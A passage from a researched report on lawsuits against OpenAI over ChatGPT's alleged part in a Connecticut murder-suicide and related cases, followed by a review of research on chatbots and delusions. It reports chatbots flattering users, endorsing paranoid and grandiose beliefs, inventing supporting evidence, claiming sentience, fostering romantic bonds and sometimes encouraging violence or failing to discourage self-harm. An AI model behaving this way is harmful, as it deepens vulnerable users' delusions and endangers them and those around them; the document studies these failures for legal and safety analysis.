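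The passage is good evidence that ChatGPT merged his religious beliefs with his fear of surveillance and treated his suspicion as a sign that he was special. It does not support the firm's much stronger claim, on the same page, that ChatGPT "convinced and encouraged" him to kill his mother and then himself, and no public conversation shows that it did.

Meanwhile, more cases were being filed in state court. In November 2025 a group of plaintiffs, including Jacob Irwin, the Wisconsin man Jargon had profiled in July, asked for eight suits against OpenAI to be managed jointly. They argued that the suits involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT, and that separate judges might rule inconsistently on questions that appeal courts had barely considered. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed after a hearing on 30 January 2026.

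Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 coordinated lawsuits. Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), the written order of 3 February, lists 12, including the Adams case. The difference is probably a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which appeared on a spreadsheet the plaintiffs emailed to the court. Murphy left it out because he had no information that anyone had given proper notice of it, but said the plaintiffs could raise it later.

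OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. Joining the group immediately delayed their cases, because Murphy paused every case until a judge was assigned to the whole group. During the pause, nobody could file a motion about discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, so the estate could not ask the court to order the release of Soelberg's logs. Murphy still required the parties to keep negotiating in good faith over any discovery already under way.

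In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case because the Adams case was already pending in state court. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which allows a federal court to defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. He also wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law by suggesting that courts must defer under the doctrine.

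Seeborg based his reasoning on the difference between the two deaths. A jury could find that GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death without finding that it caused Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. The failure-to-warn claims could also have different outcomes for the two deaths. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his observation that such claims depend on what risk the company knew or should have known about, and that the risk of a user's violence towards himself may not be the same as the risk to his mother.

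OpenAI had asked Seeborg to step aside in favour of the state court, and his ruling decided only where the case could be heard. He did not decide whether the company was at fault or whether ChatGPT contributed to either death. Hagens Berman's page gives the case status as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but easy to misread as a decision on those questions. The page now lists William Orrick as the judge, and its timeline shows no ruling after April.

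### Defect, causation and duty to a stranger

Both estates want to rely on strict liability, which makes the maker of a defective product responsible for the harm the product causes, even if the maker took reasonable care. Lyons argues that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions and put the user's own relatives at risk. But strict liability applies to products, and Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* points out that courts have typically treated software as a service. If the courts keep to that view, the estates would still have their negligence claims, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

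OpenAI's admissions about GPT-4o in its May and August 2025 posts help the plaintiffs by showing that the company could foresee delusions. The admissions are weaker evidence that it could foresee a killing, since most people with delusions never hurt anyone.

The failure-to-warn claim is also harder to make in the Adams case because a warning on ChatGPT's screen would have reached Soelberg, not his mother, and he might have dismissed it as part of the plot. The design claim fits her case better, since a chatbot that questioned his theory about the printer might have protected her even if she didn't know the chatbot existed.

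Causation will be harder to prove than the existence of a defect. Ayanian explains that in California a plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. It need not have been the only factor, so Soelberg's years of trouble before he used ChatGPT do not automatically defeat the claims. But OpenAI can cite them in its defense, and in the Raine case it has already argued that the boy's suicidal thoughts began years before he used the chatbot. Lyons alleges in her complaint that ChatGPT created a delusional world that Soelberg "was more than ready to believe". Her lawyers mean that OpenAI should have protected vulnerable users, but OpenAI can quote the same words to argue that his illness was the real cause.

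A company can argue that it owed a victim no duty even if its product contributed to the death. Courts are generally reluctant to hold one party responsible for a crime that someone else commits against a stranger. Daily Journal's *Estate sues OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged ChatGPT role in killing* (2025) identified this question of duty as the novel one in the Adams case.

OpenAI has responded most fully in a different case. A widow sued the company in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has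 also told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

OpenAI's argument about knowledge would be stronger in the Greenwich case in one way, because none of Soelberg's public chats contains a plan. It would be weaker in another, because his conversations repeatedly singled out Adams, who lived in the same house, and ChatGPT supplied reasons to think her an enemy. On the public record, OpenAI has the stronger argument if the court asks whether it could have foreseen this attack, but the estate has a real case if the court asks whether it could have foreseen that someone in Adams's position was in danger.

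OpenAI is in a much harder position once somebody has told it about the danger. In April 2026 a woman sued the company, saying that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April, the day of Seeborg's ruling, a California state judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May. The temporary order does not establish that OpenAI would have to pay damages to a third party. But the woman was able to ask for protection because she knew about the conversations, whereas Adams's estate says Adams was unaware of those in her case.

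State governments have since brought their own cases. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 (*Complaint*, 2026). Eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and say the chatbot encouraged delusions. Where these suits concern what OpenAI told the public, the states may be able to win without proving what caused any particular death.

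## What research since the article shows about chatbots and delusions

The Journal's article suggested that a chatbot that agrees with its user and remembers earlier conversations can deepen a delusion. At the time, the evidence for this was mostly individual stories. OpenAI, which has far more data than any outside researcher, published its first figures two months later.

### OpenAI's measurements

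OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as did 0.01% of messages. Au Yeung and colleagues apply the first figure to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI was then reporting, which gives roughly 560,000 people.

OpenAI warned that small changes in method could change the estimate a lot. A system that catches most real cases also raises false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases when the condition is rare. In a hypothetical case, 80,000 of the 800 million users show signs, and the system catches them all but also flags six in every 10,000 of the others. It would then flag about 560,000 people, six in seven of them wrongly. The true number could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, since the system may miss people.

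Even an exact count would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because in any group of 800 million people, some will be psychotic or manic in a given week, and some of those will write to a chatbot. To find out whether chatbots add to the total, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use them, or records of the same people before and after they started, and OpenAI published neither.

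OpenAI also tested ChatGPT's replies in more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. Its automated graders scored the new version of GPT-5 as 92% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, against 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to draw bad replies, so neither figure describes ordinary use. It also used the same written guide to good and bad replies to train the model and to grade it, so the 92% partly measures how well the model had learned the guide.

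Clinicians who compared replies found a smaller improvement, judging that the new GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. Their judgment is probably the better guide to the quality of the replies, although they were working with OpenAI and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In May 2026 OpenAI turned to risks that build up gradually, a weakness it had admitted the previous August. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. In long single conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 16% in cases of possible harm to others and by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Across separate conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default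 model, were 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions alone. Suspicions like Soelberg's, with no mention of hurting anyone, might never trigger a summary.

### Why agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

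An example with invented numbers shows how a chatbot's agreement might make someone too sure of a suspicion. A man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbour is spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 9. He tells a chatbot, and it agrees. He assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the suspicion is true as if it is false, so his odds double to 2 to 9. After five such replies they are 32 to 9, and he is 78% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies are not evidence about the neighbour, and he should still be at 10%.

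Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied this error in a computer simulation. Their imaginary user is undecided between a true belief and a false one, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions. The more she believes it, the more likely she is to voice it.
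2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth.
3. It reports one fact. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random, accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

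She therefore treats each report as 3:2 evidence for the side it supports. Once she has heard 12 more reports for the false belief than against it, her confidence in it has risen from 50% to more than 99%. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They were significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users ended up convinced of the false belief. A chatbot that made up facts at random also caused spirals, but fewer, because its inventions did not follow the user's opinions. A user who starts leaning towards the false belief voices it more often, and a sycophantic chatbot then says more in its favour.

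One proposed remedy is to stop the chatbot from stating falsehoods. This reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. With two facts to choose from, it can report one that supports the false belief 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot.

The other remedy is to warn users. In this version the user knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much from its replies. She does much better, and she soon learns to discount a chatbot that flatters her most of the time. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect, and when between 10% and 50% of replies are sycophantic, spirals are still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Combining the remedies leaves some excess risk. A warned user is more vulnerable to selected truths than to inventions, probably because selected truths look more like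 honest reporting. Eugene Torres, the accountant who thought he might be living in a simulation, came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

The simulation shows that sycophancy can be enough to produce a false conviction, even in someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence she has. It does not show how often this happens to real people. Unlike them, the imaginary user hears only from a chatbot and has no friends to contradict her. Soelberg's situation became more like hers when he broke with the friend who doubted his connection to the divine.

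### Tests of GPT-4o and newer models

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model played the user, starting from prompts about conspiracies, grandiose ideas or fringe science. Half the conversations took place in ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, and research assistants copied the messages across by hand. The other half went through the API, the connection for programmers that most researchers rely on.

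In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per turn and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The two models recommended outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, which is much better for someone whose delusions are getting worse.

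The API results differed enough to cast doubt on tests that use only the API. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times more harmful behaviour than helpful behaviour, but by early October the proportions had reversed. This fits OpenAI's report of a large improvement that autumn, but it also means a finding about a named model can go out of date within weeks.

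Sterna and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from an imaginary man who was isolated, short of sleep and developing psychosis. They measured how long each model took to treat the messages as a possible clinical problem. GPT-4o did not do so until day 22. GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7 and GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14, but neither ever advised him to step back from the chatbot. Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models had identified the problem by day 6 and advised him to step back on most days. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took until day 26, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never identified it.

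Claude Haiku 4.5 told the man to disengage on day 3, which Sterna and colleagues regard as premature. Their script continued whatever the model replied, but a real user might have switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

The most realistic of these tests, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), used 589 passages from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The model being tested wrote a new reply to each of the user's messages, and another model graded it. The test then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so the new replies could not change the course of the conversation.

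GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing an impossible belief or claiming to be conscious, in 50.3% of the replies graded for it. The rate for GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, was 15.6%. But progress was uneven. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a rate of 32.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 64.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of the relevant replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

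Longer conversations made several of these problems worse. Adding 100 earlier messages to the context window raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and reduced efforts to discourage harm by about the same amount. With 350 extra messages, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. These results support OpenAI's August 2025 admission that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges.

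There is now good experimental evidence on long conversations, but neither Kirgis and colleagues nor the DelusionEval researchers tested memory, the feature that would have linked Soelberg's separate conversations. One hint that memory matters is that the chatbots' original replies in the DelusionEval passages, most of them from GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o in the test. The lack of memory in the test could plausibly explain part of the gap. But the researchers had picked passages in which the original replies were bad, so new replies would probably have looked better in any case.

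### Chat logs and patient records

The DelusionEval passages came from a larger collection of 391,562 messages, described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained the messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. An AI model labelled every message for 28 kinds of content, and its labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time in a sample of 560.

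The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to express it.

Moore and colleagues confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. The researchers usually report that the chatbots encouraged it in a third of cases, but once give the figure as 17%, possibly confusing it with the figure for discouragement. Either rate of encouragement is alarming, though 82 messages from a few people can't establish how chatbots usually respond.

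The study included all 19 people because something had gone wrong, and it had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Most also differed from Soelberg. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories and nine discussed whether AI was sentient, but only three felt that someone was watching them. Au Yeung and colleagues also note that grandiose delusions are more common than paranoid ones in the reported cases. The logs are therefore less informative about persecutory beliefs like Soelberg's fear of his mother.

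Studies of psychiatric records avoid the problem of relying on volunteers from a support group. Moore and colleagues cite a review in which Olsen and colleagues searched a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. This could be an undercount, since notes mention chatbots only if somebody brought them up. Sterna and colleagues cite work by Bergson and colleagues that found a disproportionate number of first episodes of psychosis among the cases. That might mean chatbots can help start an illness, but first episodes are also most common among young people, who may use chatbots more.

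Individual cases show how hard it is to establish whether the delusions or the chatbot use came first. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He improved little after six weeks of medication, and meanwhile began spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. His delusions came before this heavy use, so the chatbot more plausibly hindered his recovery than caused his illness. Another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, attributes the psychosis to drugs.

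The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that such evidence can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot show that they cause or worsen psychosis. That conclusion is correct for the patient records. The experiments are stronger evidence about what chatbots write, but none measured a real person's beliefs before and after using a chatbot.

### The Gavalas log

The Journal did not have a full log of Soelberg's chats, but it later obtained one for another case. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man whose family said he had no history of mental illness, died by suicide after weeks of conversation with Google's chatbot, Gemini. The Journal reported in March 2026 that his father found the chats on his computer and that they ran to 2,000 printed pages. Gavalas first discussed his marital problems, and Gemini gave sympathetic replies. The conversation soon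 moved on to whether AI could be sentient.

The Journal published its analysis of the log in April. It covered more than 4,700 messages, according to NDTV, and traced how a delusional romantic bond grew. Gemini sometimes warned Gavalas and suggested that he get help, but it often reinforced his delusions.

The videos Soelberg selected could not have reliably shown such a mixture. The Gavalas log suggests that OpenAI may be telling the truth when it says ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to seek help, but that the encouragement may still have made little difference. The chatbot's next few messages after each warning would matter more than the number of warnings.

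Google and the Gavalas family have a similar disagreement about safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Google said Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". The family's lawsuit alleges that no self-harm detection was triggered and that no human intervened. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can give out a hotline number without alerting anyone or ending the conversation. Google also pointed to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slow to recognize psychosis in Sterna and colleagues' test, which suggests that a model can do well on self-harm and still handle delusions poorly.

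### The dispute over the label, and the limits of sycophancy

Researchers disagree about whether to call these cases "AI psychosis". In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler argue that the subject of a delusion is a poor guide to the illness behind it. Schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease can each convince a person that the neighbours are spying on him, and each may need different treatment. Grouping patients by whether a chatbot was involved could obscure those differences. Nielsen and Osler also criticise an early definition, from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), that included any worsening of psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use of AI. That definition would count an anxious person who slept worse after such use as a case of psychosis.

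Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that if a distinct condition were recognised, doctors might ask about chatbots more often and regulators could log cases much as they log drug side effects. They also acknowledge that a new diagnosis might rest on anecdotes and that the popular label implies a cause nobody has proved. Most of these benefits don't require a new diagnosis, though. A doctor can take what Au Yeung and colleagues call a "technological history" from any patient with psychosis, and the term "AI-associated delusions" describes the reported cases without implying a cause.

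Sycophancy is also only part of the explanation. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make up false statements, known as hallucination. Other research fits this view. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, random inventions produced some spirals without flattery. In DelusionEval, longer conversations increased delusional behaviour but had no clear effect on sycophancy. When ChatGPT told Soelberg that his restaurant receipt contained a demonic sigil, it invented evidence as well as agreeing with him.

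Nielsen and Osler think the focus on false beliefs is too narrow. They describe an "existential drift", in which a person still feels part of a shared world because the chatbot keeps responding, while that world becomes increasingly private. Nobody has measured this yet, and it would be difficult to measure. But if they are right, a chatbot could do harm by replacing other people even if it rarely endorsed a delusion. In Sterna and colleagues' test, both GPT-5.1 models eventually recognised the imaginary man's psychosis and gave him plenty of reassurance, but in 30 days neither suggested that he spend less time talking to it.
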